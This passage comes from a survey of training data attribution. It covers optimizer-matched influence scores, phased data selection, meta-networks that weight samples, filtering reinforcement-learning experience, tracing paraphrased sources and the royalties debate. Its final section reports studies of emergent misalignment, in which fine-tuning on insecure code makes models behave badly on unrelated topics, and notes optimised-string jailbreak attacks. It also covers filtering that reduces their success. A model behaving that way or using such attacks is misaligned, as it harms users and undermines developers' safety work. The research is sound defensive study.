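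| Method | Full fine-tuning, half kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence always came first, ahead of online SGD-influence, so matching the formula to the optimizer seems to help with selection as well as with accuracy. With 80% of the data kept, however, online AdamW-influence led the offline version by less than the variation between runs.

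The horizon explanation is also less certain than the result. Offline scores describe a run on all the data, but the new model trains on a subset and so follows a different path. Online scores always describe the current model, which could favour online selection even if a long horizon caused no extra error. More importantly, Deng and colleagues don't report a model trained on randomly chosen samples, so their results rank the selection methods but don't show that any of them beats random choice.

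### Selecting only part of the time

Scoring candidates slows training, so it would help to know when selection matters most. The three phases of influence suggest that it matters most at the start and towards the end of the run, when samples seemed to affect the final model more than those in between.

In the data value embedding paper, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on the Pile with data selection switched on at different times. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same improvement as selecting throughout and, according to the paper, reduced the computation by more than a factor of five. Selecting only in the early phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement.

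The selection rule in this test was the cosine similarity between a sample's gradient and that of a validation batch, not data value embedding. The result therefore supports the embedding-based estimates of when data matters, but doesn't show that the embeddings are good at choosing individual samples. It also comes from one small model, and the boundaries of the phases depend on the length of the run and the learning-rate schedule, so another developer would first have to find the boundaries for their own run.

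### Training a network to choose

A second network can learn to predict how much weight each sample should get, which avoids computing each score from scratch. The usual method takes a trial step with the current weights, measures the validation loss, and adjusts the selection network to reduce it. This often works worse than people expect, and Du, Zhao and Li (2026) explain why in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*.

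They first look at the simpler case where every sample has its own adjustable weight $w_i$. Let $a_i$ be the dot product of the sample's gradient with the validation gradient, which is essentially the first-order in-run score. The weight then changes by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + c\,(a_i - \bar a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the weighted average of these dot products over the batch and $c$ is a positive number. A sample gains weight only if it is better than the average. As good samples gain weight, they raise the average, so others start to lose weight. If the dot products stayed constant, Du and colleagues prove, one sample would eventually have all the weight.

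They don't stay constant, because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. But in experiments with batches of 64 or 256, a single sample received between 5% and 25% of the total weight. If one sample in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch is only as informative as about 14 equally weighted samples. The selection network's own gradients then become very noisy. Du and colleagues measured their signal-to-noise ratio at about a tenth of that of the gradients in the image classifier the network was choosing data for.

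Their remedy is to use larger batches and to give the selection network better information, such as where a sample lies relative to the training and validation data. On four image-classification datasets with synthetic training images, the two changes together gave an average gain of 5.49% over training without selection and 2.89% over the best competing method. Either change alone helped little or not at all. The results are good, but synthetic images differ from real ones in systematic ways that a network can learn to recognise, and the flaws of web text may be harder to learn.

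### Filtering experience in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers more room for filtering, because much of the data a model generates for itself is misleading. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied step-wise scores to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round of PPO, the current model, called the policy, acts in its environment. The program records each situation $s$, the action $a$ and an estimate $\hat A$ of the action's advantage, which is how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy then trains on these records, and the next round starts with new ones.

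There is no fixed validation set, since the situations that matter depend on the policy. Hu and colleagues therefore use the round's own records as the query:

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s, a)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. Raising $f$ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A record's score is the dot product between its gradient and the gradient of $f$ at the start of the round, computed with the ghost dot-product.

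The records serve as both the training data and the standard for judging it. This can still work if most of the records are right and the errors largely cancel out. In a simple navigation game, Hu and colleagues re-estimated the advantages by simulating many continuations from each situation. In the lowest-scoring records, the original estimate of the advantage often had the wrong sign, marking a bad move as good, for example.

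Hu and colleagues then removed low-scoring records in every round before training on the rest. Depending on the task, this matched the performance of standard training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. Random filtering did much worse than standard training, so the improvement came from the scores and not from using less data. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because they tried several filtering rates for each task and reported the best. In a test on making a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, the method discarded about half the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

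These scores cover only one round. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found samples in a moon-landing game that seemed harmful within their own round but helped over several. Their method follows a sample's effect through later rounds, including its effect on which data the policy collects next. They tested it by removing subsets of the data and retraining over two rounds, with the changed policy collecting new data. On two simulated robots, the LDS was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the effect on data collection made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring for methods that hold the later data fixed, although two rounds give that effect little time to grow.

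An LDS of about 0.2 is low, but it was enough for useful filtering. Liu and colleagues train for up to five rounds, score all the data, return to the starting point and train again without the worst samples. On six tasks, this method needed 45 to 75% as much data as standard PPO to reach the same performance, while Hu and colleagues' method needed 53 to 86%. But training twice takes time, and on two of the six tasks the method was slower overall than training without filtering.

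### Finding the source of a paraphrase

Tracing is harder than filtering in one respect, because the answer has to name particular documents. Wang and colleagues tested whether In-Run Data Shapley could find a training text after a rewrite. They took a Wikipedia text about a musician from the training set and had GPT-4 write several versions of it. With each version as the query, they recorded where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts:

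| Query | First-order In-Run Data Shapley | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact excerpt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Word matching with BM25 did as well as the gradient methods, or better, as long as the query kept some of the original wording. The gradient methods were clearly better only in the last row, where the query was a new text on a similar topic, such as a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. A rank of 146 is still in the top 0.05%.

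This shows that the score can identify a related text without shared wording. The text's rank doesn't show how large its score was, so it's unclear how much the text contributed. Wang and colleagues also didn't retrain without the text to see whether the loss on the violinist story would rise. Because 145 other texts ranked higher, removing this one might hardly have changed the loss.

### From contribution to payment

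Wang and colleagues argue that since a text can contribute to an output that doesn't resemble it, some data owners should receive royalties for such outputs, and the debate about copyright should cover more than near-verbatim copying.

The argument starts from the measurement that training on the Wikipedia text moved the parameters in a direction that lowered the loss on the story. It then assumes that whoever supplies data with this effect deserves a share of the revenue. Better attribution could strengthen the measurement but can't establish this moral premise.

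The main objection to paying for influence is that influence alone doesn't normally create a debt. A novelist who learned from hundreds of library books owes their authors nothing for a story that borrows none of their wording, and copyright generally protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Supporters of payment can answer that a company which learns from millions of works and then competes with their authors is in a different position from a single reader. They can also argue, as Wang and colleagues do, that people may stop producing good data if nobody pays them. But that argument supports paying enough to keep people writing, and that amount could be quite different from a share based on a validation loss.

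Even someone who accepts the premise has to choose a score, and the choice affects who gets paid. Under step-wise credit, an author's share depends partly on the shuffled order of the data, as in the earlier run with two identical samples. In-Run Data Shapley gave negative scores to 16% of the texts in the cleaning experiment. It would be absurd to charge their authors, but if a company sets those scores to zero, the remaining shares add up to more than the total. The shares also depend on the query, which the company would presumably choose.

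*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the influence they want to claim. A payment scheme would give both sides a reason to do this. They would at least need to agree on the score and the query before anyone computes the results.

### Tracing unsafe behaviour

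Several recent papers use attribution to find training data that makes language models less safe. Many of them study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The code does not resemble the harmful answers, so searching for similar words is little use for finding it.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from two models with this problem. They scored 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched samples of secure code by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers. For the Mistral model, a random insecure sample scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

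In a second experiment, closer to what a developer would need, Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 samples in Tulu 3, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% whose gradients aligned best with unsafe answers, then fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to harmful requests succeeded up to 22% less often against these models than against models trained on the full dataset. The filter also did better than one that used a language model to judge the samples, and the models' other abilities mostly stayed the same or improved. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few people would have flagged as unsafe.

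Telling secure code from insecure code differs somewhat from finding the most influential samples, because some misaligned samples do more harm than others, as *Concept Influence* (2026) points out. That paper checks rankings by removing the top samples and retraining. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on samples with high influence scores made models more misaligned, and training on samples with low scores made them less so. But the most influential samples differed between models, and the paper offers no convincing explanation of what they have in common. Ratings of how wrong and how assertive the advice was correlated somewhat with the scores, but filtering by those ratings worked less well.

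These results support gradient-based attribution more than in-run attribution. Reddy and colleagues took their gradients from a fixed model, and only from its last four blocks of layers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of the model's internal activations instead of parameter gradients, on the grounds that parameter gradients spread the effect of one sample too thinly over a huge number of parameters. Scores from the fine-tuning run itself could in principle show when a model learned a behaviour and from which samples, but in the BehaviorTrace experiment, checkpoint scores mostly picked out the steps with large gradients.
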